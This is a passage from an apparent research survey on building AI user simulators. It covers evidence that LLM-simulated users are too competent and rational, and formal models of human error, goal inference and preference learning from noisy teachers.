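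Simulated customers also predicted the agent's success less accurately for some groups than for others. The researchers sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between the agent's success with simulated and real customers. The gap was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Part of each gap is probably an artefact of how the researchers defined difficulty. They used the simulated customers' results over just five runs, so a task that failed five times partly through bad luck went into the hardest group, where the agent's success with real customers was bound to look higher by comparison.

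An agent may succeed less often with one group because it understands that group's dialect less well, even if the group makes no more mistakes than others. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details in 39.0 percent of tasks, against 25.2 percent for speakers of Standard American English. The breakdown of blame between users and agent combines the two groups. A designer who gave simulated speakers of one dialect extra mistakes until the success rates matched could wrongly attribute the agent's poor comprehension to those speakers.

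### Patients who leave out symptoms

Incomplete requests are easier to count when the researcher knows all the relevant facts. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems that might arise at home (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as an internet search.

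When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, which was worse than the control group. Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, in part because people had left out symptoms. In at least 31 percent of conversations, a relevant condition came up but the person left it out of their final answer.

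To find out what people had left out, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, though with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 70 percent. Seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, but the other nine never did. A simulated patient that always supplies the missing symptoms later would therefore be too easy to help. One participant also held back information on purpose to test the model's suggestions, which a reader with only the messages could easily mistake for forgetting.

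Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment in 300 conversations with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients did better than real people on both measures, choosing the right course of action 57.3 percent of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

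The simulated results barely predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating simulated patients' scores to people's scores. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored ten points higher on a scenario, people did too. The slopes for the three models were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the course of action, and −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for relevant conditions. Subtracting a fixed amount from the scores can't fix a simulator like this, because it also gets the order of difficulty wrong.

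### Why language models are too competent

*User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* (Lin and Tomlin, 2025) gives several explanations. Models already know most subjects, so a model playing a beginner in linear algebra understands any explanation at once and may even correct the teacher. They also remember everything in the conversation. They are trained to be helpful, and their prompt has to contain all the facts about the person they are playing, so a simulated patient tends to recite its symptoms, while a real one may not remember a symptom until the doctor asks about it in the right way.

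Models contradict themselves, but often in different ways than people do. Lin and Tomlin mention models that answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 even though they can explain how to compare decimals. People are more likely to abandon a value they claim to hold when doing so is convenient. Using a weaker model would therefore add errors without making the simulator more human.

Another reason is that models expect people to be rational. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) tested this with 9,831 choices between gambles, using only choices that at least 15 people had each answered. A typical problem might offer a certain $5 or a 50 percent chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average, but many people would take the $5.

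When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step and predict what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the option worth more on average. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o was nearly as rational when told to choose as if it were a participant. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were less rational but no more accurate, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether. In one variation, the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, and those predictions came closer to what people do.

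People also assume that others choose more rationally than they do. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues compared the preferences that GPT-4o and people inferred from someone's choices, and found a correlation of 0.97. Human judges might therefore find an over-rational simulator quite believable, so a designer also has to check its behavior against what people did.

The models in that study are now old. Most of the newer evidence is about models' own choices rather than their predictions of people's choices, although Liu and colleagues got similar results for both. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models which reason before answering still maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found choices consistent with maximising a fixed measure of value, without the instability people show when responding to prices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026)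 found that advanced conversational models were harder to predict than reasoning models, which does not by itself make them human-like.

By contrast, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models answer questions about preferences more like people do. But advanced large models often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs, which suggests that a model role-playing a person may have particular trouble simulating false beliefs. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tested 28 models on a bet with an infinite average payout, for which people will pay only a little. It found that models could give similarly cautious answers without reasoning about the risk as people do.

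The problem of excessive rationality seems to persist in 2026, at least in models that reason before they answer. Better general ability has not solved the wider problem of simulators not behaving like people either. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 on the index of similarity to people, while the older and weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) also describes simulators across recent research slipping back into the long, polite and cooperative messages of an assistant.

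### What people think but do not type

Better records of behaviour will still miss many false beliefs. In a follow-up essay, *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?* (2025), Lin and Tomlin point out that two people who say they know a mathematical method may mean very different things by "know". They suggest asking students to explain their understanding aloud while they solve problems, then giving their explanations to the simulator.

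In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected something similar on a large scale. They asked 1,058 people to complete two everyday tasks of their own choosing with an AI model, spending up to ten minutes on each. As they chatted, participants wrote notes, which the model could not see, on why they had sent a message and what they thought of the reply. The data set has 2,155 conversations and 10,174 notes.

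One participant asked for help preparing for a trip. According to the notes, they were an inexperienced and anxious international traveller who was going to a conference and found the standard checklist too generic. A transcript would show a vague request followed by a more specific one, but not the reason for the change.

Jin and colleagues had a language model rate how much of each thought appeared in the person's messages, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Reasons averaged 3.22 and reactions 2.00. Three leading models then tried to infer the missing thoughts from the conversation, and their guesses averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions on a similar scale. Designers therefore cannot safely ask a model to fill in the beliefs behind an old chat log. Giving the models the real thoughts raised their score for predicting the person's next message from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100, which is still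 poor.

The notes also show how reactions change during a conversation. Satisfied reactions rose from 67 percent early in conversations to 79 percent later, while complaints about style and scope became less common. People often kept their complaints to themselves. Jin and colleagues found 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the private notes but only 450 in the messages. A simulated user that reports every disappointment would therefore give an assistant much more feedback than real people do.

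These notes record what people believed, not whether it was true. The programmer would write that the package was missing, and someone would have to check the machine to find out that it wasn't. Writing the notes may also sharpen people's thinking, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, and so prevent some of the mistakes a designer wants to observe. Nor can the notes capture assumptions people are unaware of making. Even so, *MIMESIS* (2026) already draws on the data for 13 kinds of user behaviour, such as gradually shifting demands, that a simulator can learn to reproduce.

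The available error rates come from particular tasks, and none is a general rate of human error. The studies here did not report separate rates for contradictions or false beliefs.

| Mistake or omission | How to detect it | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete first request | Compare the message with the facts the person had | 16 of 30 medical conversations (Bean and colleagues) |
| Missing facts never added | Follow the same facts to the end of the session | 9 of 30 medical conversations (Bean and colleagues) |
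| Correct suggestion not used | Compare the conversation with the person's final answer | At least 31% of medical conversations (Bean and colleagues) |
| Customer error that contributes to failure | Read failed sessions and judge who was responsible | 33 of 45 failed shopping conversations (Seshadri and colleagues) |
| Dissatisfaction left unsaid | Compare private reactions with messages | 1,000 cases in notes, 450 in messages (Jin and colleagues) |
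| Contradiction | Compare statements, then rule out new information or a changed goal | No separate rate |
| False belief | Ask for reasons during the task, then check them against the facts | No separate rate |

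## Choosing a model of how people err

A simulated principal needs a rule that turns its hidden goal into behaviour, including mistakes. Most candidate rules come from research on inferring goals from behaviour, but a designer can also use them to generate behaviour from a goal. The rules vary in how specifically they explain mistakes, from treating every mistake as noise to tracing each one to a particular false belief.

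### Noise that depends on the stakes

A Boltzmann-rational person with goal $\theta$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a;\theta)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a';\theta)}},$$

where $Q$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action. The number $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. At zero every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the person approaches perfection. The model is popular because it has a single adjustable number and works for any task where a program can compute $Q$.

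Suppose tea is in the left cupboard and coffee is in the right. Half of all people want tea and half want coffee, and each person steps toward the drink they want 90 percent of the time. Someone takes three steps left. The chance of this is $0.9^3 = 0.729$ for a person who wants tea and $0.1^3 = 0.001$ for one who wants coffee, so an observer who believes the Boltzmann model gives odds of 729 to 1 for tea.

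A lower $\beta$ only delays this confidence. If people go the right way just 60 percent of the time, three steps give odds of about 3.4 to 1, but twenty steps give more than 3,000 to 1. The model treats each step as independent evidence because it cannot represent a single mistake that causes all of them.

The formula also cannot describe a person who usually picks the worse of two options, since the worse option never gets more than half the probability. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one but settles for the blue one when the route to the orange star is hard to work out, even though the orange star is no further away than before. Lowering $\beta$ would make this person more erratic but would never make blue the usual choice. The formula accounts for how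 good an action is, but not for how hard it is to find.

### Preferences that change with distance

Evans and colleagues keep the Boltzmann formula but use hyperbolic discounting for future rewards. A reward $U$ that is $d$ steps away counts as $U/(1+kd)$, where $k$ sets the person's impatience. With this discounting, a person's preference between two options can reverse as the options get closer.

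For example, suppose $k = 1$, a doughnut is worth 6, and a meal at a vegetarian café two steps beyond the doughnut shop is worth 10. From three steps before the shop, the doughnut counts as $6/4 = 1.5$ and the meal as $10/6 \approx 1.67$, so the person sets off for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut counts as 6 and the meal as $10/3 \approx 3.33$, so the person goes in. An ordinary discount factor cannot cause this reversal, because it shrinks both values by the same proportion with every extra step.

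What the person does next depends on whether they see the reversal coming. In full, the value of an action at delay $d$ is

$$EU_d(s,a) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the person expects to take there. A naive planner predicts $a'$ using today's preferences, takes the short route past the doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated planner predicts $a'$ using the preferences they will have on arrival, and may take a longer route to avoid the temptation.

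Evans and colleagues tested this on three recorded walks in which a person chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 percent agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. Both figures are close to one half, but a model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts.

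This model appeals to designers because it produces contradictions. The same person, with fixed tastes, can ask for a healthy meal plan in the morning and a pizza at night. But it produces only contradictions that involve delay. It does not explain why someone would answer a question differently when the wording changes, or forget to include a friend when booking cinema seats.

A cruder model of short-sightedness has the simulated person count only the rewards in the next few steps. This model fails in tasks where the only reward comes at the end. A simulated person who doesn't look that far ahead has no reason to prefer one action over another, whereas real people head roughly the right way and get into trouble later.

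### Search that stops early

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model that kind of trouble. Their simulated person can see the goal but does not think through the whole route:

1. The person draws a budget, the number of situations to consider before acting. The budget is random, and very short or very long searches are unlikely.
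2. The person explores possible futures one at a time. The chance of exploring situation $s$ next is proportional to $e^{-f(s,\theta)/\tau}$. Here $f$ is the cost of getting to $s$ plus a guess at the cost of reaching the goal from there, and $\tau$ sets how random the search is.
3. When the budget runs out, the person follows the partial plan that leads to the last situation explored. That situation is likely to be a promising one if the guess is good and the search is not too random, but it need not be the best one found.
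4. At the end of that plan, or when something unexpected happens, the person plans again.

The guess in step 2 causes many of the mistakes. In one test puzzle, locked doors guard coloured gems and each key works only once. If the guess measures distance to the gem and ignores doors, the person may use a key on the nearest door and get stuck behind a second door.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed people a run of this kind, in which the player locks the red gem out of reach. Observers recognised that the player wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened. A Boltzmann model switched its prediction to the yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key. The model assumes that people plan their whole route, so it is poor at inferring a goal that someone has just made unreachable by accident.

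Alanqary and colleagues added two other kinds of mistake. At each step, there is a small probability that the person temporarily swaps the goal for a similar one, or carries out a different action from the one planned. In a second test, players stacked lettered blocks to spell a word, and one of them spelled "paer". People guessed that the intended word was "pear", and the full model gave the same answer. The Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely, which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". Of the mistakes in these models, a swapped goal is the closest to a misstated goal, since the person pursues something close to what they want and may later notice the difference.

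The full model's guesses correlated with people's at 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the words. In an earlier pilot with eight people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found correlations of 0.89 for a limited-search model and 0.51 for a Boltzmann baseline. The full model's advantage disappears when mistakes are brief. Simpler models did slightly better on slips of action, and the Boltzmann model also did well on word-game planning mistakes that took only one or two moves to undo.

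These correlations measure how well a model matches the judgments of people who watched mistakes designed by the researchers, but a simulator has to match people who make mistakes. Observers can misjudge how others behave. In gambling experiments by Liu and colleagues, people expected others to choose more rationally than they actually do. The observers in Alanqary's study noticed most mistakes when asked, but correctly identified slips of action only 20 percent of the time. Readers who sort recorded mistakes by cause may have similar trouble.

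Evidence from people's own behaviour is scarcer and more mixed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recorded five people playing both games. Three-quarters of the way through a run, their program's top guess was correct 79 percent of the time when the goal was one of three gems and 73 percent of the time when it was one of five words.

Jacob and colleagues have the most data. They give each group of people $i$ its own distribution $p_i(n)$ over search budgets $n$, and average over it:

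$$P_i(a \mid s, \theta) = \sum_n p_i(n)\, P_n(a \mid s, \theta).$$

$P_n$ is the behaviour of someone who stops searching after $n$ steps. If the search method can stop at any point with a usable answer, computing $P_n$ for every step budget takes no longer than computing it for the largest.

| Task | Measure | Fitted budget | Fitted noise or exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mazes | Next move predicted | 44% | 20% |
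| Human chess, grouped by player rating | Next move predicted | 44.17% | 43.77% |
| Colour-naming game, grouped by player skill | Intended colour identified | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colour-naming game, grouped by difficulty | Intended colour identified | 82.7% | 83.5% |

The researchers simulated the maze players with the budget model itself, so the large gain in the mazes mainly shows that the method can recover what they built into the simulation. The gain almost vanishes with real people. The chess comparison is demanding because the rival model also searches ahead and differs only in which of its settings the researchers fitted.

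Even so, the fitted budgets make sense, because they are larger for stronger chess players and for games with more time per move. A designer could therefore use the budget to simulate a hurried user or a novice, which is harder to justify with a general noise setting. But limited search still assumes that the person knows the facts. Someone who doesn't, like the programmer with the ModuleNotFoundError, might think for an hour and still ask for the reinstall.

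### Good planning on a false map

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) make the opposite assumption. Their person plans almost perfectly but is wrong about what actions do. If $\hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)$ is the person's own idea of what follows from action $a$, then

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat{T}}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big],$$

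with $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. The only change from a standard noisy planner is that $\hat{T}$ replaces the true rules of the world.

Reddy and colleagues find $\hat{T}$ by looking for the false rules that make a person's recorded actions most probable. They need tasks whose goals they already know, and preferably several, because with a single task, the belief that every action leads straight to the target would explain any behaviour.

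Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags at one of nine possible sites. They tended to crash as if they underestimated gravity, and the rules fitted to their play described a slower game than the real one. The researchers then added an assistant that worked out where each player expected to go and fired whichever thrusters would take them there. Players landed more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

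The fitted rules evidently captured something useful about these players, but they may not describe what the players believed, since slow reactions could lead to much the same play. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people who know the true rules might plan with simpler ones because planning with the true rules is too much work. The distinction would matter if the assistant could talk, because explaining gravity helps someone who misunderstands it but not someone who reacts slowly.

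False beliefs about the current state work in much the same way. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* gives a general formula for an observer who has to infer both the goal and the belief. That 2024 paper lets beliefs change from step to step, but if the belief $b$ stays fixed, the formula reduces to

$$P(\theta, b \mid a_1,\dots,a_T) \propto P(\theta)\,P(b)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_{t-1}, b, \theta).$$

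Now suppose that 30 percent of people mix up the two cupboards for all three steps, whichever drink they want. The probability of three steps left is then $0.7 \times 0.729 + 0.3 \times 0.001 = 0.5106$ for someone who wants tea, and $0.7 \times 0.001 + 0.3 \times 0.729 = 0.2194$ for someone who wants coffee. After three steps left, the chance that the person wants coffee is $0.2194/0.73$, or about 30 percent.

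| Steps left | Chance of coffee, noise only | Chance of coffee, 30% have cupboards swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 34% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 30.1% |

Seeing the person take more steps makes the observer surer about which cupboard they are heading for, but not about whether it holds the drink they want. An assistant trained on the noise-only model would fetch tea with an estimated error rate of about 1 in 730, but it would actually be wrong 3 times in 10. It could resolve that doubt by asking which drink the person wants, but not by asking whether they are heading for the left cupboard.

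The example works only if the person keeps the false belief. Anyone who opens the left cupboard and sees tea will correct the mistake, so a realistic simulator also needs a rule for how people respond to evidence. Evans and colleagues use Bayes' rule, which may make simulated people too quick to give up false beliefs. The programmer might see an error message that contradicts the missing-package theory and not notice the contradiction.

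### Why behaviour cannot settle the choice

A designer cannot estimate the 30 percent by watching people walk. Half of the people want each drink, so 36.5 percent of them take three steps left whether the share with swapped cupboards is 0, 30 or 70 percent. The frequency of every other sequence of steps is also the same whatever the share. But if the share were 70 percent, three steps left would be good evidence that a person wants coffee.

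Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour. For any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner satisfies

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The proof takes one line, because the planner that ignores $R$ and always outputs $\pi$ satisfies the claim. The result assumes that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

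Scientists often resolve this sort of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Given a program for the behaviour itself, it takes very little extra code to describe a person who wants nothing and happens to act this way, one who wants at each moment to do exactly what they are doing, or one who wants the exact opposite and always picks the worst option. A true account of someone's goals and biases is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies.

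This second argument is less secure than the theorem because it depends on using a reasonable programming language, and the claim that the true account is longer is a conjecture with informal support. But one part of the argument needs fewer assumptions. Reversing both what a person wants and how they pursue it leaves their behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so preferring simpler programs is not enough to distinguish a person's goals from their opposite.

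Christiano reaches a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The essay considers a plan in which an AI system watches what users say and do, infers what they want and helps them get it. It calls the inference problem "easy" because it assumes unlimited computing power and data about human behaviour. The problem is still hard because, to do better than the person, the system must tell which of the person's actions were mistakes, and it could predict every action perfectly without being able to do that.

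Steinhardt and Evans have a more practical concern. Machine learning is good at predicting things that can be checked, such as a person's next action, but accurate predictions don't guarantee correct inferences about things nobody observes, such as the person's preferences. They also worry that a system may have only a short record of each person. Someone working towards a distant goal could then look erratic, and a model that fits the record well might attribute their effort to noise or an unusual taste.

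People do manage to judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone, and call these "normative assumptions". One might be that people seldom work hard to bring about the opposite of what they want.

### The designer knows the goal

The builder of a simulator can answer much of this. Because the simulator samples the goal, nobody has to infer it from behaviour or risk mistaking it for its opposite.

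The assistant still has to infer real people's goals, though, and it learns how from the simulator. Three simulators in which 0, 30 and 70 percent of people mix up the cupboards would produce identical walks. The first would train an assistant to fetch tea after three steps left, and the third would train it to fetch coffee. The second might train it to ask, if the penalty for asking is small enough. Comparing the simulated walks with real ones would not show which simulator was right.

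To choose between models of how people err, researchers need records of both what people did and what they wanted. They can assign people a goal or ask what their goal is. They can also wait to see whether someone who opens the left cupboard is satisfied with the tea. People's reports of what they want may still be mistaken.

More data can't settle some choices between models, so the designer has to make them openly. For example, a designer simulating a smoker who wishes to quit has to decide whether the craving is part of the hidden goal or a fault in the planner. The two versions could smoke equally often and express the same regrets, but an assistant would be rewarded for finding cigarettes in the first case and for helping the person stop in the second.

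### What a wrong model costs

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared many kinds of error within one framework. They start from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for a perfect planner:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

Changing one part of the Bellman update at a time models different kinds of people. Replacing $\max$ with a soft maximum gives Boltzmann noise. Raising the probabilities $P$ to a power and rescaling them gives someone who overestimates or underestimates their control over chance events. Weighting outcomes by $e^{\omega(r + \gamma V)}$ gives an optimist when $\omega$ is positive and a pessimist when it is negative. Replacing $r$ with a curve that counts losses more heavily than gains gives loss aversion, and lowering $\gamma$ gives short-sightedness.

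In simulations of each kind of person in small artificial worlds, a program inferred the person's goals from their behaviour. When the program assumed Boltzmann noise but the person had a systematic bias, the result could be worse than guessing from the prior alone. For example, a short-sighted person takes a small nearby reward because the larger one is too far off to notice. A program that assumes noise infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the larger one.

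The program often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even with the wrong strength. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness also did less harm than assuming noise. Each simulated person had only one bias, so we can infer little about how several biases combine. But the result suggests that a designer with limited data should find out which kinds of mistake people make before estimating how strong they are. The kind of mistake also mattered in the chess experiments, where engines built for one weak partner lost when paired with another that was equally weak but made different mistakes.

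Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much a nearly correct model can mislead. They first show that when actions are continuous, for any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose goal the model gets badly wrong, with an error of more than half the largest squared distance between any two goals. They construct this person, however, by altering behaviour at exactly the actions in the data set, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

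Their second result rules out such constructions. Let $\theta^*$ be the true goal, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, $\pi^*$ the person's real behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the model of it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\big].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, averaged here over the situations the person gets into. Improving the model of the person steadily lowers the bound on the error. The bound holds if the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the goal, where $c$ measures how strongly it curves.

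Hong and colleagues checked this with simulated biases and with ten people playing Lunar Lander. They trained a network to imitate the pooled human play, then moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards the imitation. The error in the inferred goal shrank as they did so, with no sudden failures. This was an easy test, because the goal was a single number, the position of the landing pad.

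The cupboard example falls outside this guarantee. Let $\theta$ be how much more someone values tea than coffee. If 30 percent of people have the cupboards swapped and the rest of the error is Boltzmann noise, the chance that someone steps left first is $0.3 + 0.4/(1+e^{-\theta})$. This levels off at 30 percent for people who strongly prefer coffee, and its logarithm is not concave there. The bound also uses the distance between real and predicted behaviour at the true goal, which nobody can measure without knowing what the person wants. A model could perfectly match a record of people with unknown goals and still be far from their real behaviour by this measure, just as the three cupboard simulators are far from one another.

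Later theory has tried to establish when a wrong model of human behaviour is harmless. Skalse's 2025 summary of *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes work that seeks the exact conditions for each standard model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* examines how large the resulting errors can be. Both start from the concern that real people are more complicated than any of the standard models. The Boltzmann model nevertheless remains in use, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac relied on it in 2026.

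### Mistakes that reveal the goal

Chan and colleagues also found that mistakes can make a goal easier to infer. In one of their tests, a simulated driver merges into traffic, and an observer tries to work out which of four sets of preferences the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars whatever their preferences, so the observer learns almost nothing. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead does the same unless they care a lot about speed, in which case they leave the road to overtake.

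The researchers measured the observer's average $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the true preferences, so lower is better. Guessing among four possibilities scores $\log 4 \approx 1.386$. The observer scored 1.383 with the seven-step driver, almost the same as guessing, and 0.690 with the three-step driver, about the same as narrowing the four possibilities to two and guessing between them.

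Boltzmann noise can help for a similar reason. A perfect chooser who prefers tea to coffee takes tea every time, whether the preference is slight or strong. If a Boltzmann-rational person takes tea 73 percent of the time, an observer who knows $\beta$ can work out that tea is worth $1/\beta$ more to them than coffee. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases an observer can identify the goal completely from this noisy behaviour but learn nothing about it from perfect behaviour.

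In simulations of small random worlds, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did. These results use the best setting for each bias, chosen after the fact, and extreme settings often made inference worse. The observer also knew exactly which bias the simulated person had. With real people, the benefit would depend on having a good model of their mistakes, and the same behaviour misleads an observer with a bad one.

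Simulators usually include mistakes to make the assistant cautious about requests. Seeing realistic mistakes could also help it learn what they indicate, much as a teacher can tell from a wrong answer which step a pupil misunderstood. The assistant can't practice this with simulated people who never err, and arbitrary errors would teach it the wrong associations.

### Learning the errors from data

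If every ready-made model leaves something out, a neural network could instead learn how people plan. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this idea and found that learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. However, the researchers had to replace exact planning with an approximation that a network could adjust, and this lost far more accuracy than the learning gained. Better approximations could reduce that loss but would not remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, so a learned planner also needs tasks with known goals or some assumption about what people are like.

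The 2019 paper recommends a compromise between free learning and fixed assumptions. Several of the models above already make such a compromise. Jacob and colleagues fix the search method and learn only how long each group of people searches, while Reddy and colleagues fix the planning and learn a few physical quantities. The simulated builders that produced the best house-building assistants also combined two approaches, adding planning to imitation.

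A designer can also combine models, either within one simulated person or across a population. Alanqary and colleagues combined three kinds of mistake in a single simulated person, and the cupboard example mixes people who have the right map with people who don't. For a coding assistant, it would be reasonable to start with some simulated users who hold a specific false belief about their machine and others who plan too hastily, with all of them making occasional slips. The designer should estimate the share of each kind of user from sessions where someone checked what the user needed. Without such sessions, the designer can train with several plausible shares and see whether the assistant's behaviour changes. If it asks before reinstalling the package both when a share is 10 percent and when it is 40 percent, the exact figure matters little.

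## What unreliable teachers show about random and systematic error

Researchers have long trained simulated robots using simulated people who make mistakes. These people only judge what the robot did, which is a simpler job than an assistant's principal has. Researchers can therefore easily add one kind of error at a time and measure how much harm it does.

### Learning from comparisons

It is hard to write a formula that rewards a good backflip, but easy to recognise one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore trained agents by repeating three steps:

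1. The agent acts, and a program picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from what it did.
2. A teacher watches each pair and chooses the better clip, calls it a tie or declines to compare.
3. A neural network called the reward model learns to give each moment a reward, so that the clips the teacher preferred get higher totals. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the agent to collect as much of this predicted reward as it can.

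If the reward model gives clips A and B the totals $\hat R_A$ and $\hat R_B$, it predicts that the teacher will choose A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R_A}}{e^{\hat R_A} + e^{\hat R_B}}.$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options. People typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and 30 minutes to five hours of their time was enough for most of the tasks.

Christiano and colleagues also ran the method with the person replaced by a program that looked up the true reward of each clip and always chose correctly. Such a program costs almost nothing, and the researcher can score the finished agent against the same reward.

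### Five faulty teachers

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of standard tests for this kind of learning, uses scripted teachers that make mistakes. Each teacher has access to the true reward $r_t$ at every step $t$ of a clip with $H$ steps, but errs in one way. In the table, $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the true total rewards of clips A and B.

| Teacher | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Chooses A with probability $e^{\beta R_A}/(e^{\beta R_A}+e^{\beta R_B})$ | $\beta = 1$ |
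| Flipped labels | Finds the better clip, then reverses the answer with probability $e$ | $e = 0.1$ |
| Skipped queries | Gives no answer if $\max(R_A, R_B) < \delta$ | $\delta$ adapts |
| Ties | Calls the clips equal if $\lvert R_A - R_B\rvert < \delta$ | $\delta$ adapts |
| Short-sightedness | Chooses the clip with the larger $\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ |

The random-choice teacher is Boltzmann-rational. It picks the better clip 73 percent of the time when the clips' totals differ by 1, and more than 99 percent of the time when they differ by 5. The flipping teacher errs just as often on obvious pairs as on close ones.

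The next two teachers never choose the wrong clip. One skips pairs in which neither clip earns much reward, and the other declines to rank clips that are almost equally good. Both use a threshold $\delta$ equal to a tenth of the reward the current agent earns on average over the length of a clip, so the threshold rises as the agent improves. The short-sighted teacher gives the last step full weight and each earlier step 10 percent less than the one after it, like a person who mainly remembers how the clip ended.

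These teachers are still in use. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts all five to a setting where people approve or reject one clip at a time.

### Random flips keep the order

Suppose a teacher would choose clip A with probability $p$ before any flips. With flip rate $e$, the probability becomes

$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e.$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, this probability rises with $p$ and equals one half when $p$ does. A flip rate of 10 percent lowers 80 percent to 74, and a flip rate of 40 percent lowers it to 56. The better clip still wins more often than it loses, so enough comparisons will reveal the right order. At a flip rate of one half, every answer is random, and above that the order reverses.

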